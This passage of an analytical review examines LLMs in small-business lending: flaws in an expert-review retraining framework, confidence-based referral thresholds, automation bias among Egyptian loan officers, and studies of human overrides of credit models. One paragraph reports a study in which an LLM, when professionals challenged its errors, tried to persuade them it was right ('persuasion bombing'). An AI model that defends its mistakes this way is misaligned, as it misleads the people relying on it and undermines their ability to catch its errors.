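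Kappa measures how much the experts agree with each other beyond chance, not whether the model is right. Suppose three experts review ten of the model's decisions, and all three reject the same seven and accept the same three. Observed agreement is 1, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Kappa is then (1 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 1, the highest possible score, even though the experts consider the model wrong 70% of the time.

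Now suppose that a better model makes ten decisions. All three experts accept seven of them, and two of the three accept each of the others, so the majority accepts all ten. Observed agreement is 0.8, because only one of the three pairs of experts agrees on each split decision. The experts chose "accept" in 27 of their 30 ratings, so expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, so the better model scores far lower.

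Llama 3's decisions had the highest kappa, which Sachan and colleagues count in the model's favour. The high kappa means that the experts agreed with one another most when they judged Llama 3's decisions. The share of those decisions that they accepted would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

The sample was also small, at 70 cases over the three rounds. If the experts would accept 82% of a model's decisions in general, the share in a random sample of 70 could easily fall between 73% and 91%. A sample drawn mostly from uncertain cases would also make the model look worse than it is on ordinary ones.

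### Whether explanations stay the same

The experts saw each explanation as a heatmap, with words that favoured funding in green and words that favoured rejection in red. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients produced the scores behind the colours by estimating how much each word contributed to the model's decision. SHAP had the highest kappa, meaning that the experts rated its explanations most alike, but they could have all rated them poor. Kappa also doesn't account for the order of the categories, so a disagreement between "good" and "excellent" counts as much as one between "poor" and "excellent". The study didn't test whether explanations help a reviewer make better decisions.

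The framework also tests whether an explanation stays much the same when the wording changes. Developers rewrite a report without altering its meaning, run the explanation method on both versions and compare each word's scores. If "overdue" has a score of 0.40 in the bakery's original report and 0.38 in the rewritten one, the explanation has barely changed. If the score drops to 0.05, the method is reacting to incidental wording, and an underwriter shouldn't rely on it.

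The printed formula gives less stable explanations a higher total when it combines this result with kappa. It averages the changes in score, so a larger number means a less stable explanation, and then adds that average to kappa, where a larger number is better. With equal weights and a kappa of 0.6, an average change of 0.02 gives a total of 0.31, and an average change of 0.35 gives 0.475. The framework requires a total above a threshold, so the less stable explanation is more likely to pass. Sachan and colleagues probably meant to subtract the change or convert it into a similarity.

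Even a perfectly stable explanation for approving the bakery could rest on an incomplete list of debts.

### Retraining and the final scores

After each round, developers add the cases the experts reviewed to the training data and fine-tune the model again. They are meant to stop when the kappa for decisions and the combined score for explanations are high enough and entropy and perplexity are low enough. The printed formula for counting rounds reverses this, because it adds a round when the model meets all four conditions and resets the count to zero when it doesn't.

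A model could meet all four conditions by being confidently wrong in ways that all the experts recognise. The framework measures accuracy separately, using the F1 score and the Matthews correlation.

F1 combines precision and recall. If "fund" is the class of interest, precision is the share of the model's "fund" decisions that match the labels, and recall is the share of reports labelled "fund" that the model also classifies as "fund". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

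The Matthews correlation uses the counts of all four possible results: correct "fund" decisions (TP), correct "reject" decisions (TN), wrong "fund" decisions (FP) and wrong "reject" decisions (FN). It is (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). A score of 1 means every decision matches its label, 0 means the decisions are no better than guessing, and −1 means every decision is the opposite of its label.

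The table gives the published scores after three rounds. The share of decisions that match the labels is calculated from each model's precision, recall and Matthews correlation, which are consistent with each other if about half the reports have each label.

| Model | F1 | Matthews correlation | Decisions matching labels | Mean perplexity | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.816 | 0.630 | 82% | 34 | 1.1 |
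| Llama 2 13B | 0.795 | 0.588 | 80% | 40 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.700 | 0.410 | 71% | 45 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.653 | 0.366 | 68% | 46 | 1.9 |
| BERT-large-uncased | 0.164 | −0.543 | 23% | 80 | 3.25 |

Llama 3 leads Llama 2 13B by about two percentage points. If the scores come from 1,200 reports, a gap that size may well be due to chance.

BERT scored −0.543, which is strange because a model that has learned nothing scores about 0. Reversing all its decisions would change the score to +0.543 and put it ahead of Mistral and Llama 2 7B. BERT had therefore learned to tell the two kinds of report apart but labelled them the wrong way round. The most likely cause is that someone swapped the labels during training or scoring. Sachan and colleagues report only that BERT performed worst.

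After three rounds of expert review, the model still funded weak firms and rejected strong ones, a fault that an experienced underwriter should notice. Kappa, which measures agreement between raters, would not have exposed it, since experts who all saw the problem would have agreed with one another.

### What the models had to match

Sachan and colleagues don't state whether the labels record repayment or past funding decisions. Llama 3's score of 82% could therefore mean that it told good borrowers from bad ones, or that it imitated the underwriters who made those decisions.

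The labels more likely record past lending decisions than repayment outcomes. The models' answers were "fund" and "reject", and applicants whom a lender rejected have no repayment record with it. About half the reports were labelled "reject", which would be an extraordinary default rate if it meant default, unless the researchers had balanced the sample. In an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Human-AI Collaboration to Mitigate Decision Noise in Financial Underwriting*, Sachan, Almaghrabi and colleagues (2024) studied a specialist lending firm and pointed out that developers use experts' past judgments as labels to train and evaluate algorithms. They recommended that lenders check how consistent those judgments are before investing in AI.

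If the labels are past decisions, a model that learns them perfectly also learns the underwriters' mistakes. Suppose underwriters have often approved firms with unlisted debts. A model that rejected such a firm would be marked wrong, even if the firm later defaulted. For the same reason, Llama 3's errors can't be converted into bad approvals and wrong rejections.

The researchers also don't report a test set kept separate from the model's development. They used 4,800 of the 8,400 reports for training and the other 3,600, in three sets of 1,200, for validation and improvement. A model may do well on cases that shaped its training and worse on new ones. The last set may have been new to the model when the researchers first used it, but they don't state whether the final scores were measured then or after the last retraining.

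The experts' task was to agree or disagree with the model's answer, so they saw it before they judged the case. An expert who would otherwise have rejected the bakery might go along with "fund" after seeing that answer from the model. Any such tendency would make the model look more accurate, and it would also affect the retraining, since the reviewed cases go back into the training data. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned an "agree" or "disagree" into a training label, or what they did when the experts contradicted the original label.

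There is also no score from before the first round, so Llama 3 might have improved a great deal, slightly or not at all. Even a clear improvement might have come from training on more data. If the experts reviewed 70 cases in every round, they contributed 210 at most, compared with 4,800 in the original training set. To isolate the experts' contribution, the researchers could have retrained one copy of the model on the reviewed cases and another on the same number of extra, unreviewed cases, then compared the two on fresh reports.

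The experts in the study only marked the model's work. No underwriter decided the same kind of case both with and without the model, so the study gives no estimate of overreliance or underreliance.

### The referral rule

Once the model is in use, the framework accepts the model's high-confidence decisions and refers the other files to an expert. This resembles the traffic light systems described earlier, except that the model's uncertainty determines which files are yellow. Developers can use the experts' decisions on referred files to retrain the model again, either periodically or after a large drop in accuracy.

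For Llama 3, Sachan and colleagues propose accepting decisions with an entropy below 0.164 and a perplexity below 47.824. If entropy is calculated with the standard formula for two possible answers, the entropy threshold is strict, because a decision passes only if the model gives it a probability of at least 97.6%.

These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It gives entropy a range of 0 to 1 but reports a mean of 1.1 for Llama 3, which is above that maximum, and even higher means for the other models. The means may measure the model's uncertainty about each word, where entropy can go well above 1 (four equally likely words give 2 bits), while the threshold may measure its uncertainty about the decision. If both are on the same scale, the mean is nearly seven times the threshold, and the rule might refer most files to an expert. A lender couldn't apply the rule without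 knowing whether the scales match.

A lender would also need to know the rule's coverage and risk. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, a 2026 paper, defines coverage as the share of cases that the model decides alone and risk as the share of those that it gets wrong. Sachan and colleagues report neither for their thresholds, so the rule might accept 10% of reports and hardly any of the errors, or 90% of reports and nearly all of the errors.

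### Why confident errors pass

Under the referral rule, the lender would probably approve the bakery's loan without an underwriter seeing it. The coverage ratio in the model's input is 1.30, and the model has learned that 1.25 is enough, so it might give "fund" a probability of 99%. The entropy would then be 0.08, well below 0.164, and the report's ordinary wording would keep perplexity low. Entropy measures how strongly the model favours an answer given its input, which doesn't mention the oven loan.

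Models can also be confidently wrong when they have the right information. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested models including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are closely related to two models in the lending study. They selected general-knowledge questions that a model consistently answered correctly, but the model sometimes answered wrongly when they asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who wanted help with a school project.

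The researchers then looked for the confidence threshold that best separated these wrong answers from correct ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. This held for three measures of certainty, including the probability of the first word of the answer. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors but also flag more correct answers. The test involved no underwriters or loans, and the researchers chose settings that tend to produce mistakes, so the percentages don't apply to lending.

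These errors were partly systematic. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, Simhi and colleagues found a 27% overlap between the confident errors in two different settings, compared with under 4% for random selections of its errors. Further training to follow instructions made confident errors more common. The basic Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its wrong answers, while the instruction-trained version assigned at least 0.9 to about the same share. Lenders are more likely to use instruction-trained models, because these are easier to direct.

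A lender could instead ask the model for the same decision several times and refer the file if the answers differ. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement for written answers by grouping them by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. With five answers, it ranges from 0 when all five agree to 2.32 bits when all five differ (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026). But if the model approves the bakery all five times, the semantic entropy is 0 and the file isn't referred, even if the approval is wrong. In Toles and colleagues' loan chatbot test, described earlier, models mostly repeated their mistakes.

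Repeating a question catches errors that vary from one answer to the next, and some lending decisions vary considerably. In one test in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), models approved or rejected invented loan applicants under a written bank policy. The smaller Llama models' decisions remained hard to predict even when the applicant and the wording of the request stayed the same. Referral to an underwriter would be useful for such a model, though a lender might prefer not to use the model at all.

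*When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that entropy predicts errors much better on questions that need little or no reasoning, so it mainly reveals missing knowledge. Deciding whether an insurance payment belongs in the bakery's cash flow takes reasoning, so entropy may predict errors less well there.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, show that a referral signal can easily look better than it is. They used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. It worked well on a set of school mathematics problems, where a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in 87% of random pairs. It also seemed to work on artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule that counted the digits and operations in the question did equally well without using a model. On the same problems,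 the probabilities that the model gave to its own words were worse than chance at identifying its errors.

A lender can run the same kind of check by testing whether referring the largest loans or the longest reports catches as many errors as using entropy. If it does, the lender doesn't need to calculate entropy.

### Setting a threshold

Lenders often have to choose a threshold from a limited number of past cases, and a threshold that looks safe on those cases may not be safe on new ones. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compared ways of choosing thresholds on six datasets for tasks such as content moderation. Simple methods exceeded their error limit in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for a method with a statistical guarantee. Even a lender that finds no errors in 100 accepted files can be 95% confident only that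 the true error rate is below about 3%.

According to *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), the threshold should also rise with the cost of an error, because a stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves more cases for people to review. If bad approvals cost a lender more than wrong rejections, this is a reason to require more confidence for the model to approve a loan without human review than to reject one. The rule in Sachan and colleagues treats both decisions alike.

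*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a medical study, had experts review an LLM's classifications of patients' treatment and measured the error that remained after each round. The lending study could have done the same. The medical study's own confidence score was off by about 6 percentage points on average, and the LLM's stated confidence by about 28. The LLM's stated confidence was too low, which made the remaining error look larger than it was. Reviewers relying on it would have had to check 84% of patients before the estimated error fell below 5%, although the actual error was already below 5% after about 63%.

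Even a good threshold only determines which files an underwriter sees. Suppose Llama 3 decides 1,200 applications and gets 221 wrong, in line with its 82% score. The rule accepts 600 of these decisions without review, including 55 errors, so coverage is 50% and risk is 9.2%. The other 600 files, with 166 errors, go to an underwriter who, like the hypothetical reviewer described earlier, corrects 30% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions. The underwriter fixes about 50 errors and adds about 22, which reduces the total from 221 to 193. Of those 193, 55 are confident errors that nobody reviewed, 116 are errors the underwriter reviewed but didn't correct, and 22 are errors the underwriter introduced.

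## Whether loan officers accept wrong recommendations from a language model

Retraining removes some of a model's mistakes, but others will reach the underwriter who reviews its memos. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the errors that automation bias produces into errors of commission, such as approving the bakery because an LLM recommended it, and errors of omission, such as never looking for the oven loan because the memo doesn't mention it.

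The closest evidence comes from an experiment in Egypt, where 720 loan officers judged past small business applications and two thirds of the officers had advice from a chatbot. Those officers overrode at least a fifth of its correct recommendations. The published results leave out the comparison that would show whether its wrong recommendations misled them.

### What a test of automation bias needs

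Suppose 200 underwriters judge the bakery's application, with the oven loan disclosed in the notes. A researcher gives 100 of them, chosen at random, an LLM's memo recommending approval, and 80 approve. The other 100 have only the documents, and 65 approve. Overreliance is 80%, but the memo accounts for 15 percentage points of it, because 65% of underwriters miss the oven loan without it. If 80 of the unaided underwriters had approved, overreliance would still be 80%, but there would be no sign of automation bias.

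The researcher has to choose the groups at random, because the busiest underwriters might otherwise use the memo most and check it least. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research that found people are especially likely to skip checks of automated advice when under a heavy mental load. Lenders' ordinary records often have no unaided group. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, for example, Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied a FinTech company where a predictive credit model processes every application before a loan officer decides.

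The researcher also has to know which recommendations are wrong, either by planting errors or by using past loans that defaulted. Defaults are a weaker test of how well reviewers check, because a firm can fail even if its application looked sound. Some of the recommendations must be right, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### An experiment with 720 loan officers

Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, recruited loan officers with an average of 6.3 years of experience from 29 Egyptian microfinance institutions. Each officer judged ten applications unaided and then ten more in a second round. The applications came from loans that one of the institutions had already made, so the outcomes were known. Of the 50 borrowers, 30 had repaid and 20 had defaulted by falling at least 90 days behind.

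The officers' decisions affected their pay but no live loans. They earned 10 Egyptian pounds for approving a loan that the borrower repaid and 15 for rejecting one that defaulted. They lost 15 for approving a loan that defaulted and 10 for rejecting one that the borrower repaid. Including a base payment of 400 pounds, they earned 417 on average for a 50-minute session, about 7% of a typical officer's monthly income.

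For the second round, Jung randomly assigned the officers to three groups of 240. The first group worked unaided. The second read a recommendation for each application and two reasons for it. The third got the same recommendations and reasons, and could also ask the chatbot questions. Jung labels the second group's tool "non-generative AI", but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the reasons for both groups, so "read-only" and "chat" are clearer labels for the two tools.

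Jung, not GPT-4o, chose the recommendations, fixing them in advance so that eight out of every ten were right. The chatbot correctly recommended approving all six loans that borrowers had repaid and rejecting two of the four that had defaulted, but it wrongly recommended approving the other two. GPT-4o wrote two reasons for each decision it was given, much as GPT-4 did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Jung told the officers that the chatbot was ChatGPT.

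Holding the recommendations fixed meant that each application came with the same advice whatever name was on it. The fixed advice was also far better than GPT-4o's own. When Jung asked GPT-4o to predict which of the 50 loans would default, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 60% for approving every application.

### How often officers followed the advice

In the second round, unaided officers made the right decision on 55.3% of applications. The read-only group was right on about 64.2% and the chat group on about 61.9%. The advice helped, but officers who accepted every recommendation would have been right on 80%.

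Jung doesn't report what share of the recommendations officers followed, but the accuracy figures limit the possible range. Let c be the share of correct recommendations that officers followed and w the share of wrong ones. Since 80% of recommendations were correct, accuracy is 0.8c + 0.2(1 − w). The read-only group's accuracy was 0.642, so c = 0.5525 + 0.25w. If these officers followed every wrong recommendation (w = 1), they followed about 80% of the correct ones. If they followed none of the wrong ones (w = 0), they followed about 55% of the correct ones. Their underreliance, the share of correct recommendations they didn't follow, was therefore between about 20% and 45%. For the chat group, the range is 23% to 48%.

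These figures are far higher than the 5% underreliance of the hypothetical reviewer described earlier. At least in this setting, officers rejected a lot of good advice.

Accuracy alone doesn't limit overreliance. *Addressing Gender Bias in Small Business Lending* (Jung, 2024), the experiment's registration, lists whether officers followed the AI's decisions as a primary outcome. It is dated December 13, 2024, about four weeks after the experiment's start date. The 2025 paper compares follow rates between groups but doesn't report average rates or how often unaided officers approved the loans that the chatbot wrongly recommended.

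That last figure is essential because, in the first round, officers who received neither advice nor any other intervention approved 71% of the loans that had defaulted. If officers with the chatbot followed 71% of its wrong approvals, overreliance would be 71%, even though the chatbot might not have changed any decisions. Jung could determine whether it did from the existing data, since the unaided group judged the same applications in the second round.

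The overall gain in accuracy, 7.8 points for the two AI groups combined, doesn't rule out automation bias. If the advice had made officers 20 points more likely to approve the two bad loans the AI recommended, but about 15 points more accurate on the other eight, overall accuracy would still have risen by 7.8 points.

The gain also depends on how accurate the advice was. If read-only officers followed 71% of the wrong recommendations, they followed 73% of the right ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. At the same follow rates, if the advice had been right only 48% of the time, as GPT-4o's own predictions were, officers would have been right on about 50% of applications, worse than they did unaided. This estimate is rough because officers might trust a less accurate chatbot less, and its errors would include wrong rejections.

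### What officers asked the chatbot

Officers in the chat group asked about 19% of the wrong approvals and 20% of the right ones. They would probably have asked about more of the wrong ones if they had sensed the errors. They asked about 37% of the rejections, though every rejection was right. Officers had some reason to be more suspicious of the approvals, because Jung had told them that about 60% of the loans were repaid on average and the chatbot recommended approving 80%.

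Officers didn't use the chat much. Jung instructed them to ask about at least three of the ten applications, but they asked about 2.3 on average, and 93% of the exchanges ended after one question. Half the questions expressed weak disagreement with the recommendation, 10% expressed strong disagreement, and the rest were neutral or asked for information. The chat group still spent 45% more time on the applications than the read-only group and was no more accurate.

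An LLM may also defend a mistake when someone questions it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose errors in an LLM's output. Instead of correcting itself, the LLM tried to persuade them that it was right, a behavior called "persuasion bombing". An underwriter who doubts a ratio in an LLM's output would do better to check the bank statements than to ask the LLM whether it is sure.

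### Male and female names

The experiment's main purpose was to measure gender bias. Each application had a male name for some officers and a female name for others but was otherwise identical. In the first round, officers who received no intervention approved 75.2% of applications with male names and 70.8% of those with female names, a gap of 4.4 percentage points.

Most of the approval gap between male and female names came from weak applications. Among loans that later defaulted, officers approved 75.8% of those with male names and 66.1% of those with female names. Among loans that borrowers repaid, the gap was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The gap was also large for applicants who had been late on their last loan (11.1 points) and for those with credit scores of 700 or below (9.7 points). Jung concludes that officers were generous to weak male applicants rather than harsh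 to strong female ones. The evidence gives this some support, but the difference in the gap between weak and strong applications is only marginally significant when they are sorted by late payment or credit score, and it isn't significant when a statistical model sorts them by predicted repayment.

According to the abstract, officers with generative AI were more likely to follow approval suggestions for low-quality loans with male names, but the detailed results are more complicated. Based on the published regression, the table shows how many percentage points more or less often the chat group followed each kind of recommendation than the read-only group.

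| Recommendation | Female names | Male names | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a loan that defaulted (wrong) | −6.3 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| Reject a loan that defaulted (right) | −1.2 | +1.3 | 0.1 |
| Approve a loan that was repaid (right) | −2.9 | −5.0 | −4.0 |

Overall, the chat group accepted wrong approvals about as often as the read-only group, but it did so more often for men and less often for women. Those two effects differ by 11.3 points, which is the only clearly significant result in the table. Jung's text gives 11.3 points as the difference between the groups for men, but that difference is 5.0 points.

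Officers in the chat group followed wrong approvals 8.8 points more often for male names. This is close to the 9.7-point gap among defaulted loans in the first round, when nobody had AI. In the read-only group, the gap was 2.5 points in favour of women, but this was not significant. So reading a fixed recommendation probably suppressed the officers' existing bias, while being able to question the advice probably let that bias return rather than creating a new one. Jung similarly suggests that people follow a fixed recommendation more mechanically and use their own discretion more in a conversation. The second-round gap for unaided officers would help to test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

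The officers' questions fit this account. They asked about 23% of the wrong approvals for women and 15% of those for men, and they expressed more disagreement in their questions about women. The extra scrutiny was useful for bad loans, so the problem was that men received less of it.

The chat group was slightly less accurate than the read-only group, probably because its officers overrode more of the correct approvals (bottom row of the table). They overrode about four percentage points more, and correct approvals made up six of every ten recommendations, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.3-point difference in accuracy. That difference may be due to chance, though. In the abstract of a later paper on the same experiment, *Human-in-the-Loop Bias in AI–Assisted Lending*, Jung also reports that interactive features made officers more likely to override correct recommendations.

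### Whether higher pay makes officers check more carefully

In the first round, Jung randomly assigned a quarter of the officers to double performance pay, with twice the reward for a right decision and twice the penalty for a wrong one. Another quarter received feedback on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link men with careers and women with family. Another quarter got both, and the rest got neither.

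Doubling the pay closed the gender gap, reducing it by 6.6 points, more than its starting level of 4.4. It also increased the average time officers spent on an application from 66 seconds to about 73. Feedback with double pay reduced the gap by 4.8 points without officers spending more time. Feedback alone reduced it by 3.9 points, which was not significant. But the effects of pay and feedback did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that pay works better.

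Doubling pay had little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points for applications with male names and fell by 2.1 points for those with female names, but the statistical evidence for both changes is weak. A lender could use higher pay to make officers treat applicants more equally, but this result only weakly supports using it to reduce bad approvals.

About half the officers with a chatbot were on double pay, because officers kept their pay scheme in the second round and Jung randomly assigned AI within each first-round group. However, the paper reports no results for the combination of double pay and AI advice, so a lender can't learn from it whether better-paid reviewers catch more of an LLM's mistakes.

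The gender results suggest that higher pay may not have affected bias in the same way when officers used the chatbot. The chat group followed wrong approvals 8.8 percentage points more often for men than for women, even though half its officers were on double pay. If double pay had removed the gap for that half, the gap among the others would have to be about 18 points, nearly twice the unaided gap for defaulted loans in the first round. It is at least as plausible that some of the bias remained despite higher pay when officers could question the advice.

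### How far the Egyptian results apply to credit memos

The officers had about a minute for each application in the first round. Each application took up a fifth of a printed page and listed facts such as monthly income, loan size, days late on the last loan and credit score. It included no financial statements, notes or coverage ratios, and officers couldn't visit the business. They reported spending an average of 10.5 hours on each loan in their ordinary work.

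None of the wrong recommendations depended on a misread or missing figure that an officer could look up. The applications did contain useful clues, since a credit model trained on 561 loans from the same institution predicted outcomes with 83% accuracy, though Jung had deliberately chosen loans that were easier to predict. But an officer who approved a bad loan might still have read everything carefully and made a reasonable judgment. The experiment therefore tests whether officers defer to bad judgments about risk, not whether they would find the bakery's oven loan.

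The applications were also unusually uncertain, since Jung excluded applicants with very high or very low credit scores, and every loan had already been approved once. Officers may override less when most applications are easy to judge. Their reluctance to accept good advice could well carry over to credit memos, since it appeared among experienced officers with money at stake, but the effect would probably differ in size.

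### A trial at a commercial bank

*Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro et al., 2026) describes a registered trial that is much closer to ordinary lending. A commercial bank is giving its loan officers a generative AI tool that helps analyse applications and is customised with the bank's policies, product information, manuals and past matches of products to clients. The first phase covers 40 of the bank's 80 branches. Castro et al. group these into 20 pairs of similar branches and randomly choose one in each pair to have a facilitator, an employee who encourages colleagues to use the tool and helps them with problems.

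The trial can show whether a facilitator leads officers to use the tool more or make better credit assessments, but not whether the tool itself improves decisions, because all 40 branches get the tool and the standard training. The other 40 branches will receive the tool later and might serve as a comparison until then, but it's unclear from the registration whether the bank chose the first 40 at random.

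A facilitator who persuades officers to trust the tool could reduce underreliance and increase overreliance at the same time, so more use of the tool wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions. To separate the two effects, Castro et al. would need to know which of the tool's assessments were wrong, but the registration doesn't mention planting errors or checking each assessment. The intervention was scheduled to run from September 1, 2026 until the end of 2027, and there are no results yet. Even when it ends, many of the loans may be too recent for bad approvals to have led to defaults.

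### Financial analysts and accountants

Some evidence comes from related professions in which a reviewer can check documents. *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which three professional financial analysts answered questions about large banks from thousands of pages of public disclosures. For each question, analysts were randomly assigned either to search the documents unaided or to use an LLM tool built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and accept its first answer without opening the documents. The researchers compared all the answers with those an earlier team had produced through a longer review.

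Unaided analysts matched the earlier team on 52.9% of questions, and the tool's first answers matched on 58.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The time per question fell from 4.0 minutes to 0.3. About 41% of the tool's answers didn't match, and the analysts had to accept them because the rules gave them no way to reject an answer. The study therefore can't measure automation bias, but it does show that a lender's reviewers who approve whatever the LLM produces would be much faster on this task and make many errors, though perhaps no more than people working quickly on their own.

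The analysts later answered the same questions again, and this time they could ask the tool follow-up questions or open the documents. This took 1.2 minutes per question, and Botti and colleagues report that it improved accuracy more than accepting the first answer did. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the analysts had seen the questions at least two weeks earlier. The result is still encouraging for credit memos, where the reviewer also has source documents to consult. But the analysts were working on disclosures by the world's largest banks, no loan depended on their answers, and three volunteers are too few to represent underwriters in general.

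The reviewer's seniority may also matter. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of accountants using AI in which senior staff intervened when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff more often accepted its output at face value, even when the system had flagged it as uncertain, and gained less from using it. The study's registration, *Human + AI in Accounting*, describes a plan to assign generative AI to individual accountants by coin flip. However, researchers cannot randomly assign seniority, so the gap between senior and junior staff may partly reflect other differences, such as the clients they handle.

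In Egypt, the chat version of the advice raised accuracy by 11.1 points among less experienced officers and 3.8 points among more experienced ones. Jung suggests that experienced officers relied more on their own judgment. This would have lowered their accuracy, because they were right only 57% of the time without the advice, which was right 80% of the time. If an LLM's errors are in the figures, the same independence could lead an underwriter to the oven loan.

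## When overriding a credit model improves the loan

An underwriter's independence helps a lender only if the underwriter knows something useful that the model doesn't, or judges the same facts better. Records from working lenders give some idea of when that happens. The people studied in this section all made real lending decisions using predictive credit models, and none of them reviewed a credit memo written by an LLM.

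### Officers and models working separately

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, compared loan officers with a machine-learning model, using records of more than 30,000 loans from 2011 to 2015 at a large Chinese lender to small businesses. The officers read each borrower's details and accounts, could phone the borrower for more information, and then set the size of the loan. Borrowers were randomly assigned to officers, so consistent differences between officers' decisions came from the officers themselves.

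Liu trained the model to predict repayment from the recorded data, then calculated what the lender would have earned by giving larger loans to borrowers with lower predicted risk. On loans held back from training, profit rose by at least 38%, but this is an estimate because no borrower received a loan on those terms.

The model did better mainly because it used more of the file. It found 147 variables that helped predict repayment, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also cut loans by more than the risk justified when the accounts contained alarming figures. These figures did signal risk, appearing in the accounts of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't.

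The same figures also led officers to gather more soft information. An officer who saw a sudden fall in the bakery's cash flow might lend too little, but might also phone the owner and learn that a flood had closed the shop for a month. Liu measured soft information as the part of an officer's decision that the recorded data couldn't explain, and this measure strongly predicted how loans turned out. When Liu trained a model on the loans of the officers who were best at gathering soft information, it made better decisions than either the officers or the original model.

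*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) provides stronger evidence on how human and algorithmic underwriting compare, because it reports a randomized experiment with real loans. However, the loans were for cars rather than businesses. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

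In both studies the model was better at using recorded data. A reviewer who sees the model's recommendation could add soft information or reintroduce errors the model avoids.

### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen and colleagues studied a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang where loan officers make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. Its customers are small business owners who typically borrow several hundred thousand yuan. Loan officers made all the decisions until 2020, and a model made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. A government cap on interest rates then stopped the model from setting rates high enough to cover the risk of lending to risky borrowers, and it rejected so many applicants that the lender struggled to grow. The lender hired new loan officers to make the final decisions, so part of their job from the start was to approve applicants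 the model would reject.

The model uses gradient boosting, a method that adds together many small decision trees. The system collects more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the national credit registry and records of personal spending, and uses LLMs and image recognition to analyse some of this material. The officer receives a report that recommends approval or denial and includes a loan amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends denial.

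The officer then holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer, the employee who handles the application. After the meeting, the officer can change the terms as well as the decision. The officer approves a credit limit, and the borrower decides how much of it to draw.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended denial for 60.9% of them. On average, the officers set a higher limit than the model recommended (161,846 yuan instead of 126,947), a lower interest rate (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and a longer term (25 months instead of 17).

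The loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan under the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the model's. The officers' pay would have to come out of that difference of 1,044 yuan, or about 9%, because the profit formula counts only the money lent and repaid. Chen and colleagues report that the officers' terms were more profitable on 57% of the loans and no more profitable on the rest.

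### One loan in detail

The 12,109 yuan is an estimate because the lender never made these loans on the model's terms. Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with one real loan. The model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it within the year. The lender's profit was 5,933 yuan, with the payments discounted to their value on the day of the loan.

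To estimate the profit under the model's terms, Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much. The hypothetical loan is therefore 50,000 yuan, which would earn 3,491 yuan at the model's higher rate. They attribute the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount actually borrowed, to the officer.

The model's terms would have earned 7.0% per yuan lent, compared with 5.9% for the officer's. The officer's decision comes out ahead only on the assumption that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the model's terms. But this borrower drew 100,000 yuan, which the model's limit would also have allowed. The same amount at the model's rate would have made a profit of about 6,982 yuan, so the officer's decision would have reduced the lender's profit by about 1,049 yuan.

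The same thing happens across the whole sample. Let k be the model's limit divided by the officer's, and let mₒ and mₘ be the profit per yuan borrowed on the officer's and the model's terms. The officer's measured contribution, as a share of the amount borrowed, is mₒ − k × mₘ. If both sets of terms earn 6% and the officer doubles the limit, the contribution is 6% − 3% = 3%, even if the officer has learned nothing about the borrower. If the borrower defaults and the lender loses 40% of the amount borrowed on either set of terms, the contribution is −40% + 20% = −20%. An officer who raises every limit will therefore have a positive measured contribution as long as enough of the loans are repaid.

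Loan size mattered far more than anything else. A statistical model that used the difference in loan size, along with the month, industry and officer, explained 37% of the variation in officers' contributions. When the difference in interest rate replaced loan size, the model explained 4%, and when whether the officer had overridden a denial replaced it, the model explained 3%. After accounting for size, rate and term, Chen and colleagues found that overriding a denial made no difference to officers' contributions.

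### How the interest rate changed the result

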